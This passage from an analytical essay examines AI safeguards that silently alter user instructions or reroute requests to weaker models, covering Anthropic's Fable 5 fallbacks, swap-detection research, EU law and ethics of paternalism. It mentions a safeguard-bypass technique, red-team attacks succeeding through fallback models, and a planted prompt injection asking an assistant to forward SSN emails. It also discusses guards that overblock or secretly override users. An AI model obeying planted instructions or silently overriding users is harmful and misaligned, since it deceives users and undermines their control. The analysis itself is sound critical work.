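The other was that the safeguards might go against the model's preferences. When Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the plan, Mythos 5 raised several concerns. Anthropic reports that it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the later design, with its open fallback, but still had some concerns. Anthropic doesn't expect to resolve these fully, but says it is working to reduce them to a level the model finds acceptable.

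Anthropic does not list the concerns, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model objected to misleading users, to losing abilities or to something else. The interviews are also uncertain evidence because, according to the card, Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its own reports and repeatedly asked Anthropic to check them against its internal states. The reasoning failures are firmer evidence, and they matter whether or not the model can suffer, because they show that trying to weaken a model in one field can disrupt how it thinks.

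### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Days after the reversal, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a technique for bypassing the safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

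Many users then became convinced that Anthropic had made the model less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking company took about a day to discover that the model was unchanged but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

This counts somewhat against Mowshowitz's argument, because the fallbacks were supposed to be visible by then and people were suspicious anyway. Users can't learn from a notice about one request how often fallbacks happen or how much they lower the quality of a long piece of work. But the suspicion was at least easy to settle, since outsiders could establish that a second model was answering.

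In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its biology classifier applies. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, mainly on everyday questions such as how to interpret lab results. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the remaining biology requests went to Opus 5, a newer model than the one used at launch. Anyone who had accepted the original fallback was now getting a different substitute.

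Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but its classifiers still block some harmless work as a margin of safety. paddo reports that Anthropic also published the effect on performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote, even though the tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs.

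A fallback can also make a system less safe. Anthropic tested how well Fable 5.1 resisted attacks with its safeguards switched on, as customers would use it. In one of these tests, the classifiers sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came from the fallback model's answers, and none came from the 2,826 answers by Fable 5.1. The classifiers had sent the most dangerous-looking requests to a model with weaker defences.

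The classifier was right to react to these deliberate attacks, and ordinary users would see far fewer fallbacks. The result still weakens the usual excuse for altering a request without asking, that the altered version is safer. For a request that may contain an attack, a refusal would have been safer than either model's answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the fallbacks make Fable 5.1 score slightly worse on alignment than Mythos 5.1, because a fallback model sometimes carries out a request that Mythos 5.1 would refuse.

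The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which one underlying model has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards for the public and looser ones for approved organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also finds that the two differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic has expanded the programmes through which biomedical and cybersecurity organisations can apply for Mythos. These organisations can avoid the fallback if they get approval in advance, but Anthropic decides who is approved.

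### Can users detect a swapped model?

If users could reliably tell which model had answered, a company would find it harder to hide a switch. Researchers have worked on detecting this mostly because some companies sell access to models made by others, and may save money by supplying a cheaper version.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a batch of answers from a paid service with a batch from a copy of the model that they run themselves. Their test measures how similar the answers are within each batch and between the two:

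$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the service, and $k$ can count the positions at which two answers match. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 40 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 40, the result is $40+40-80=0$, and there is no sign of a swap. If they match at only 30, the result is $40+40-60=20$, and the service is probably running something else.

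A test of this kind typically detected 77.4% of the changes the researchers made to a model, using about ten answers per prompt. They then checked 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published versions. This doesn't prove dishonesty, since a company may have compressed the model to run it faster or accidentally introduced an error.

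Users of ChatGPT or Claude can't easily do the same. The test needs a trusted copy for comparison, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5.3-Codex or Fable 5. It also looks for a difference across many answers, so it would struggle with a guard that alters only a few. At Anthropic's rate of 0.03%, an auditor who sent 1,000 typical requests would have only a 26% chance of receiving even one altered answer:

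$$1-(1-0.0003)^{1000}\approx 0.26.$$

One odd answer in a thousand would barely change the average. An auditor who focused on AI development would find more of them, but would still have to tell deliberately weakened answers from ordinary mistakes.

Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They find that tests based only on a model's text are weak when the substitute closely resembles the advertised model or when the company uses it for only some requests. Tests work better with the probabilities that the model assigned to each word, but many services withhold these. The researchers therefore turn to secure hardware on the company's side that can certify which model ran.

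Such a certificate would have exposed the secret switches in Codex. A certificate covering only the model's weights might have missed Anthropic's original safeguard, because a modified prompt or a steering vector leaves the weights unchanged. It would also have to cover the text the model received and anything the company added while the model ran.

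## European duties to give reasons and keep records

Users can rarely prove that a company changed what they asked for, so they rely largely on the law to make the company tell them. European law sometimes requires this. The most detailed duty is in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and web hosts.

Article 17 of the act applies when a hosting service restricts a user because the user's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The service might remove a post, suspend an account, stop payments or make a post harder to find. It then owes the user a "statement of reasons", which must cover:

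- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts behind the decision, including whether somebody reported the content
- whether software detected the content or took part in the decision
- which law or term the content allegedly breaks, and why
- how the user can challenge the decision, through a complaint, an outside dispute body or a court

The statement is due by the time the restriction takes effect. A service doesn't have to provide one if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive bulk advertising. Separate rules cover official orders to act against illegal content. Apart from the bulk advertising exception, Article 17 doesn't let a company withhold the statement because it might help people evade the company's safeguards, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding the weakening in Fable 5.

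### Danny Mekić's missing posts

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student, posted a link on X to a news article about EU plans to scan private chats for child abuse images. X's detection software flagged the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X then restricted his whole account. His name stopped appearing as a suggestion, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who didn't follow him no longer saw them in their timelines.

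X did not tell him about the restriction, and he found out two days later when other users said they couldn't find him. On 16 October X reviewed the post, decided the restriction was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. He learned which post had led to the restriction from a lawyer's letter in January 2024.

Mekić represented himself in two cases before the Amsterdam District Court. In the small-claims case, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled on his contract and the Digital Services Act. X argued that he had kept the main functions of his paid account, that its terms allowed the restriction, and that three messages to him had satisfied Article 17. X also cited the enormous number of posts on its platform in its defence.

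The judge rejected all of this. The first of the three messages was an automatic reply that didn't mention any restriction. The second was too general, and X could not prove that it had arrived. The third, the January letter, didn't explain how to challenge the decision. X's size didn't help its case, because the act expects more of large platforms. The judge also held that X could not rely on terms that let it withdraw paid services "at any time and for any reason", because such terms are unfair to consumers.

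The court concluded that X had breached Article 17 but declined to issue a formal declaration, because Mekić by then knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from X's failure to give them. It declared a breach of contract and awarded him $1.87, the subscription fee for the days of the restriction. It also ordered X to give him a working contact point. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes the award as the first damages under the act, but the judge based it on the contract.

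The same court had ruled on his data protection claim a day earlier (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. X said the decision wasn't fully automated because people had set the detector's parameters. The court replied that no person had taken part in the decision to restrict this account. The effect on Mekić was significant because he used the account professionally and because being linked to child abuse could have had serious consequences.

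X should therefore have told him when it imposed the restriction and explained what would happen next. The court accepted that X could restrict an account while it investigated a post, and faulted only how it had informed him. The small-claims judge, however, held that the unfounded restriction itself breached the contract. An operator whose guard reacts to a false alarm could face either objection.

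The data protection ruling also gave Mekić access to "Guano", X's chronological log of every action taken on an account. The court held that the entries about him were his personal data and set a penalty of €4,000 for each day X failed to comply.

X first offered Mekić information if he signed a confidentiality agreement, but he refused. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, the court then declined to lift the penalties because X could have complied and chose not to. X later released the log but blacked out large parts of it, which it claimed were trade secrets.

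ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, ruling on 14 April 2026, read the full log and rejected most of the redactions because X had described general risks without showing how these entries would help anyone get around its systems. The court let X withhold employees' names and give only the day of each automated action, since bot operators might learn from the exact times how fast X's defences react.

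The appeal judges took the concern about probing seriously but required X to justify it field by field. Under that approach, a company could withhold a classifier's exact score or reaction time but still have to disclose that it had intervened. The Dutch state secretary for justice told parliament that grounds for refusing access succeed only in exceptional circumstances (van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). Still, Mekić waited two and a half years for a proper account of a five-day restriction.

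### Why most AI agents fall outside Article 17

Mekić's case is close to a hidden alteration by a guard. He told X to publish his posts, and X published them to fewer people than he had paid to reach. Nothing on his screen showed this, so, like the user who thinks the old backups are gone, he had no reason to look for a problem.

Article 17, however, covers only hosting, which means storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. An agent that books a flight or edits a file is not mainly storing information. But a chatbot that saves conversations or lets people publish them stores information for users, and a court might treat that part of the service as hosting.

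Even then, the change has to be one of the listed restrictions. Moving a file to an archive or adding a cat to a picture doesn't fit any of them well. Withholding a feature might count as suspending part of the service, so a fallback to a weaker model is more likely to qualify. The company must also have acted because the user's content was illegal or against its terms. A guard that archives backups because deletion is hard to undo is acting for a different reason.

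The GDPR applies more widely, because it covers any organisation that handles personal data. If X's log of actions on Mekić's account is his personal data, a guard's log of what it did to a named user's instructions very probably is too, and the user can ask to see it. The organisation has to tell the user without being asked only if the effect on the user is significant. In a case about a politician's Facebook page reported by IRIS, a legal newsletter, the court found that Meta's hidden reduction of his reach had a significant effect, but that deleted posts and warnings on the page did not. By that standard, archiving forty backups would rarely qualify, so the organisation would usually not have to tell the user, who would then have no reason to ask for the log.

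The Amsterdam District Court told X to avoid words such as "may" and "possibly" when explaining what it does with a person's data. According to Hogan Lovells, the Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines on automated decisions recommend giving a short overview first, with more detail a click away. For an AI guard, "The guard moved 40 backups to the archive" would be a good overview.

### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

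The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, who use them in their work and are often the operators. Most of the relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as machinery, or stand-alone systems for eight listed areas of use, including hiring, education, credit and policing.

The high-risk rules had been due to apply from August 2026, but amendments published on 24 July 2026 postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to the industry association Leaseurope.

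| Article | Duty | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 13 | The provider gives deployers instructions on the system's limits, human oversight and logs | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
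| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months and informs its workers; for the listed uses, it also informs people subject to decisions | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 50 | People learn that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Systems that interact directly with people, at any level of risk | August 2026 |
| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role in a decision that seriously affects someone | The listed high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure | Unclear |

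It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The amendments postponed the chapter that contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, but Article 86 is outside that chapter. A person might therefore already have a right to an explanation, but no settled way to show that the right covers the system.

Article 50 is the only one of the six that clearly applies to ordinary chatbots and agents today. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, confirms that the amendments did not defer the duty to disclose AI interactions. But this duty only requires a basic disclosure, which ChatGPT could satisfy by making clear that it is an AI system, even while sending a user's message to a model the user hadn't picked. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated pictures, but these marks don't reveal that a prompt was rewritten.

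The high-risk duties go further, but they mostly benefit people other than the user. Suppose a recruiter tells an agent to rank job applicants using everything it can find about them, and a guard removes the search of their social media accounts. The employer must tell the applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and a rejected applicant may be able to get an explanation. The provider's instructions to the employer should describe how the guard generally behaves, but these articles don't require anyone to tell the recruiter that this ranking left out the search.

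Article 12 would probably require the removed search to be logged. The logs must help identify risks and let the provider and deployer monitor how the system works, and an auditor could hardly monitor this ranking without knowing that the guard had changed its inputs. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

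### When missing records help the injured person

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives companies a financial reason to keep records. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they weren't careless. It expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

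A guard sold to other companies can be a component of their product. If a defect in the guard makes the whole agent defective, the injured person can claim against the agent's manufacturer. They can also claim against the guard's maker if the agent's manufacturer had the guard built in.

Suppose a parent asks an agent to delete duplicate photos. The guard rates deletion as too risky and has the agent merge the duplicates instead, which corrupts the originals. The parent sues the guard's maker. The parent would normally have to prove that the guard was defective, that the photos were lost and that the defect caused the loss, but the evidence about the guard is on the maker's servers.

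Under the directive, if the parent presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the saved instruction and the damaged files, the court must be able to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the guard was defective. The maker can try to rebut this presumption, and the parent still has to prove the loss. The court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect.

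A maker that kept no log in order to have nothing to withhold would take a risk. The presumption for withheld evidence might not apply, but a court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Breach of a mandatory safety requirement is another ground for presuming a defect, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a product without legally required logging equipment. That example will matter for high-risk AI systems once Article 12 applies.

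A maker without a log would also struggle to defend itself when the guard had not caused the loss. The agent may have corrupted the photos after the guard approved its plan unchanged, or the parent may have deleted them by hand. A record made at the time, which Walgreens lacked in *Correa*, could show within minutes that the guard was not at fault.

The directive is less useful to the business in the backup example. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, harm to property or the loss of data. The directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, or bills for unwanted storage. The business would have to sue under its contract, as Mekić did.

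### A sample record

The table shows what a guard could store after moving the forty old backups. "Ordinary" means an office backup agent that isn't high-risk. The last column covers the same guard inside a high-risk system once the postponed rules apply. Article 12 doesn't list fields for such systems, so "probably law" marks the fields without which the monitoring it requires would be hard to do.

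| Field | Entry | Ordinary | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 May, 14:02:07 | Prudence | Probably law |
| Original instruction | Delete all backups older than 30 days to free disk space | Prudence | Probably law |
| Planned action | Delete 40 files, 400 GB | Prudence | Probably law |
| What ran instead | Moved the 40 files to the archive on server B | Prudence, with one exception | Probably law |
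| Reason | Deletion is hard to undo; rule 7 of guard version 3.2 | Prudence | Probably law |
| Authority | Operator's rule; user not asked | Prudence | Prudence |
| Notice | Message shown to the user at 14:03 | Prudence | Prudence |
| Way to reverse it | User can delete the archive from the message | Prudence | Prudence |
| Expiry of this record | 12 November | Law, if the record identifies a person | Law, with a six-month minimum |

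Backups that contain personal data are the exception. The GDPR requires a business to be able to show that it complies, and it can't show that it erased a former customer's records if it doesn't know that a copy is on server B. The GDPR also requires a limit on how long the business keeps personal data, though the date doesn't have to appear in the record itself.

Both columns list the fields for authority and notice as "prudence", although these fields matter most to the user. A system could meet the AI Act's logging duty with a complete technical history that left both out. The pharmacist's note on a prescription form is simpler, but it shows the order and the change side by side.

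### What the record costs in privacy

A log of altered instructions can be sensitive, because people tell agents about illnesses, debts and colleagues they want to report. An employer who can read every instruction that a guard objected to has a list of each time an employee seemed to be doing something wrong, including the false alarms. File names can also be revealing. If the log lists a backup named after a former customer, the customer's name stays in the log after the business has erased everything else.

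The legal deadlines also conflict. Under the liability directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the manufacturer's liability usually lasts ten years from the product's release. A maker that thought only about lawsuits would keep everything for a decade, but data protection law lets it keep personal data only as long as it needs them. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping records from high-risk systems, so records kept only that long may be gone by the time someone discovers a loss.

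Most of the burden comes from how much the record contains, and a designer can reduce that. The backup record needs to include the instruction, the number of files and their new location, but it can omit file contents and replace file names with codes. The guard also doesn't need to keep such a record when it doesn't intervene. If it intervened as often as Gusto sees blocks in Claude Code, recording only interventions would leave about nine in ten sessions out of the log. A high-risk system would have to log more.

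The company can also notify the user by sending them a copy of the record. The user then has the evidence even if the company deletes its own copy after six months, and can decide how long to keep it. This works badly when the user's employer controls the inbox, and it doesn't help an applicant or customer who never received the copy. For the forty backups, the user would learn from a message of a few lines that the files still exist.

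## Ethical arguments about consent, notice and their limits

European law seldom requires a company to tell users that a guard changed an instruction, and almost never requires it to ask them first. A company can therefore obey the law and still treat its users badly. The simplest moral defence of changing an instruction without telling the user is that the company didn't have to help at all.

### Does a right to refuse include a right to alter?

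An operator may normally refuse an instruction. Some argue that it may therefore also give the user something less than they asked for, such as an archived backup or a milder picture. On this view, the user has no complaint because they end up with more than a refusal would have given them.

This comparison covers only what the user receives. After a refusal, the user also knows the job is not done, and can do it by hand, try another tool or drop the idea. A hidden alteration removes that knowledge, and in practice the alternatives too, because the user has no reason to look for a second tool when the first seems to have worked. For the same reason, Mrs Troppi would have been better off with no pills than with the wrong ones.

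An agent also acts in the user's name. Suppose a tenant tells an agent to email her landlord that she is leaving on 31 May. The guard flags this as hasty and changes the message to say she is "thinking of leaving". The landlord doesn't treat that as notice, so she owes another month's rent. The operator was entitled to refuse to send her email, but not to send a different one in her name.

Telling her about the change helps only if she can still do something about it. If she hears that afternoon, she can write to the landlord again and lose very little, but if she hears on 2 June, she only learns why she owes the rent. Specific notice is therefore enough if it arrives before anyone relies on the change and the change is easy to undo. Both conditions usually hold for a picture made from a rewritten prompt. They often don't hold for a sent email or a completed purchase, so the guard needs case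 consent for those.

A right to refuse lets a guard leave out a separable part of an instruction if the user is told promptly, but it doesn't let the guard add an action that nobody requested. If an agent books a flight, doesn't book the hotel and immediately tells the user, the guard has openly refused half of the request. The parts of some requests aren't separable. A user who asks an agent to move money into an account and then pay the rent from it does not want the payment without the transfer.

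### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's soft paternalism

Overriding an instruction is easier to justify when it doesn't express what the user wants. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a person about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe. He argues that if there is no time for a warning, a bystander may seize the person and turn them back without any real infringement of liberty, because the person "does not desire to fall into the river".

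Mill says that if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn the person and then let them cross, unless they are a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Someone who is grabbed on the bridge also knows it at once and can argue about it afterwards, which a user can't do when an AI guard silently changes their instruction.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under what he called soft paternalism, others may stop a person from harming themselves only if the choice is not substantially voluntary, for example because the person is confused or misinformed. They may also interfere briefly to find out whether it is voluntary. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which overrides even a free and informed choice for the person's own good. He thought we should demand stronger evidence that a choice is voluntary when the harm is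 serious or irreversible. A guard could reasonably check more carefully before an agent wipes a disk than before it renames a file.

An instruction planted by an attacker isn't the user's choice, so ignoring it is hardly paternalism. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI handles such text differently depending on where it appears. When the instruction is on a web page, the approved response simply doesn't follow it. In another example, the user pastes in an article about productivity whose last line asks the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any matches to a stranger. The approved reply summarises the article, points out the line and asks whether the user meant it. The difference makes sense because a user who pastes in text may have meant every word, as in the wind-tunnel case.

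A slip is closer to Mill's bridge case. A user might type "delete the backups from the last 30 days" but mean the older ones. The guard can't be certain this is a mistake, because the recent backups might be corrupt. Feinberg's temporary interference fits this case well, since the guard can hold the deletion and ask. If it deleted the older backups instead, it would replace the user's possible mistake with one of its own. OpenAI also wants its models to ask before a potentially damaging action if the user seems to have left out a "not".

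A photographer tells an agent to delete the only copies of an old shoot, reads a warning that this is permanent, and confirms. Mill and Feinberg would both let her do it, though a hard paternalist might not. Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), argues that people often choose badly even by the standard of their own goals, and that the state may sometimes stop them. But she defends public laws, such as a ban on cigarettes, which people can read and campaign against, so even her full argument gives no reason to archive the photographs without telling the photographer.

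Mill allowed society to prevent harm to other people whether or not the person causing it agrees, so the guard doesn't need the user's consent to stop an agent from emptying somebody else's bank account. But it can usually do that by refusing the instruction. Changing the instruction needs a further reason, such as when a car is moving too fast for a refusal to prevent a crash.

Secrecy is perhaps easiest to defend when a user asks for a poison recipe and gets one designed not to work. A refusal might send a would-be poisoner elsewhere, while a false recipe wastes their time. But the guard will sometimes be wrong about who is asking, and a toxicologist who trusts the false recipe could get hurt. If the practice became known, people would also have reason to doubt the company's genuine safety advice. An open refusal withholds the same dangerous information without these risks.

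### Presumed consent and terms of service

Doctors operate on an unconscious patient without asking because they assume the patient would agree. People call this presumed consent, although the patient has not agreed to anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". The surgery is justified because doctors can reliably predict what the patient wants and waiting for an answer would be dangerous. German and Swiss law on mandates requires much the same two conditions before an agent departs from instructions.

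A guard's user is often at the keyboard and can be asked, so the second justification often doesn't apply. The prediction is also a weaker justification than it seems. If 95 users in 100 would accept archiving instead of deletion, a guard that always archives overrules the other five. Those five are likely to have unusual reasons for deleting, such as a legal duty to erase the data, and may lose far more than the 95 gain.

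An operator might reply that users accepted such changes in its terms of service. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Reading its terms should have taken at least 15 minutes, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Of the participants, 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed clauses that let the network share their data with employers and claim their first-born child as payment.

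Accepting terms may bind a user legally, but a click after 51 seconds is very weak evidence that the user agreed to any particular alteration. To give standing consent, a user has to know what kind of change they are allowing. The first time a guard is about to archive a file instead of deleting it, it could ask, "Should I do this whenever you ask me to delete something?" The user would then understand the change and care about the answer when making the decision.

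Such consent should also expire. OpenAI proposes recording an agreed scope that lists the permitted tools and the maximum cost, and requires every scope to include a "shutdown timer". When the timer runs out, the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. An expiry date would help with fallbacks too, because the substitute model can change after the user has accepted it, as it did with biology requests to Fable 5.

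### When a machine does better by disobeying

If a guard knew what users wanted better than their instructions expressed it, altering those instructions might simply be good service. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when this is true. In their model, a person knows what they want and a robot doesn't. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The value of an action $a$ to the person is

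$$R(a)=\theta^{\top}\phi(a),$$

where $\phi(a)$ lists the action's features, such as how much disk space it frees, and $\theta$ gives the weight the person puts on each feature. People make mistakes, so the person orders action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(a)/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the person almost always orders the best action. As $\beta$ grows, the orders become random.

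The robot estimates $\theta$ from the orders it has received. Milli and colleagues define its "autonomy advantage", $\Delta$, as the expected value of the robot's action minus that of the action the person ordered. They prove that a robot which always takes the action with the highest expected value, given the orders so far, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. If the person makes more mistakes, the robot eventually gains more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn from the less reliable orders.

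The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots an incomplete list of the features that mattered. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots given extra, irrelevant features still did better than an obedient one. It is therefore safer for a guard to consider irrelevant factors than to omit something the user cares about.

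The backup example shows how this happens. Suppose that 80% of users who say "delete" only want disk space, and the other 20% also need the data gone. Everyone values the free space at 6 points. The first group would also value being able to recover the files, at 4 points. The second group doesn't care about recovery but values erasure at $e$ points. Deleting the backups gives users an average of

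$$0.8\times 6+0.2\times(6+e)=6+0.2e,$$

and moving them to an archive on another machine gives

$$0.8\times(6+4)+0.2\times 6=9.2.$$

Archiving is better as long as $e$ is below 16. If erasure is worth 4 points, the guard raises the average from 6.8 to 9.2 by disobeying. If erasure is worth 30, because a privacy law requires it, disobeying lowers the average from 12 to 9.2. A guard whose list of features doesn't include erasure will archive the backups in both cases, because it scores deletion at 6 points whatever the value of $e$.

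The table adds two options to those in the model. If the guard archives the backups and reports it, users who need erasure can delete the archive themselves, and the effort is assumed to subtract 2 points. If the guard asks first, every user gets what they prefer.

| What the guard does | Average value if erasure is worth 4 | Average value if erasure is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 6.8 | 12.0 |
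| Archives silently | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Archives and tells the user | 9.6 | 14.8 |
| Asks first | 10.0 | 15.2 |

Telling users afterwards recovers most of the benefit of asking them first. The table subtracts nothing for the burden of answering a question. If that burden were more than 0.4 points per user, telling them afterwards would be the better choice, unless the change caused harm before they could reverse it. The figures also depend on people answering the question more carefully than they wrote the instruction, which may not be true of someone who has already approved fifty prompts that day.

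The model has two other limits. Its robot has the same goals as the person, whereas a guard may be serving the operator. And $R(a)$ is based on outcomes, so it leaves out a user's resentment at being overruled unless the designer adds that as a feature.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a robot has a bad model of a person's preferences. The robot always obeys during a trial period and compares each order with what it would have done. They show that a robot which picks the preferences that best explain an order should almost always agree with the first order it receives. If the robot often disagrees, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, a trial of ten orders helped the robots that were missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run.

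An operator could do something similar by running a new guard on real tasks without letting it change anything, then asking users about the cases in which the guard would have overruled them. Today's models are much better at guessing what people mean than those of 2017, but a guard still can't account for a privacy duty that nobody has mentioned to it.

### When silence is deception

People often withhold information without deceiving anyone. Thomas Carson argues in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that withholding it can amount to deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. In his example, a tax adviser knows of an exemption that would save a client a lot of money but doesn't mention it, so the client naturally concludes that none exists.

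A user who asks an agent to delete files and then sees "Done" will believe that the agent deleted them. The designer of the guard can predict this belief, so a system that archives the files instead and shows "Done" deceives the user, even though the word "deleted" never appears.

Not telling the user about a change is harmless when the user would not care about it. A guard doesn't need to announce that it corrected a misspelled folder name, and a user who has switched off notices of minor changes has no reason to expect them. OpenAI's test for disclosure is whether information "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". This test suits guards fairly well if the designer applies it from the user's position. For example, whether a file still exists is material to almost anyone who has asked for it to be deleted.

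Deception also normally requires intent, so a designer who never thought about notices has misled users through carelessness, not deceived them. Once users complain, leaving the notice out becomes a choice, and carelessness is no longer an excuse. A general disclosure does not fully answer the charge of deception either. Someone who has read that a service may rewrite prompts has been warned, but may still wrongly believe that a particular picture came from their own words.

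### Do users prefer partial help?

People often say they hate refusals, and a large experiment seems to support giving them part of what they want. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot replies each, for a total of 3,840 ratings. They gave participants a harmless or harmful motive for each request. The replies were of five kinds: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal with a suggestion of something related, partial compliance and full compliance.

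Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was harmful. Partial compliance came second, and it reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Whether a reply matched participants' expectations mattered far more than their assigned motive.

The partial replies, however, did not mention that anything was missing. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make them "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and to leave out any statement of refusal. They call the effect "an illusion of compliance". Some participants must have noticed the vagueness, since the survey asked how far the chatbot had complied, but nobody told them what it had withheld. The study therefore shows that people prefer a vague answer to a refusal, but not that they would accept hidden withholding if they knew about it.

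Participants also rated partial compliance as more transparent than a flat refusal, even though a refusal such as "I can't answer that" makes it clear that the system is withholding something and the partial reply hid this. People's sense that a system is open with them is evidently a poor measure of whether it is, and an operator that relied on satisfaction scores could reward concealment.

The participants also had nothing to lose from an incomplete answer, because they only read prepared replies to single questions and filled in a survey, and never used the replies in their own work. A fairer test would give people a real task, tell half of them what the reply had left out, and compare the two groups' satisfaction and results.

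### Does telling people weaken the protection?

Experiments on "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options, give some reassurance to a company worried that a safeguard will stop working once it is announced. *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (George Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) tested a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care with one answer already selected. The preselected answer still influenced people who were told about it, whether before or after they filled in the form. *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Hendrik Bruns and colleagues, 2018) found much the same with a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions. Explaining the default's influence and purpose did not significantly weaken its effect.

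If guards work the same way, an operator could openly label archiving as the default and most users would still keep it, so the protection would survive disclosure. But the same result is a problem for the view that disclosure leads to real consent, because it suggests that many people read the explanation and carry on as they would have anyway. A guard that alters an instruction also goes further than a nudge, since the user may have no other option.

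Too many messages can make people ignore all of them. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts and seem to have formed a similar habit. Yet in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings and found that people often heeded them. Users clicked past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and fraudulent sites, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Warning design and the frequency of false alarms probably explain much of that difference.

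This evidence counts mainly against asking users to approve every change. A later notice doesn't have to interrupt anyone, and users can check it when something looks wrong. An operator could list minor changes and interrupt users only for changes that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

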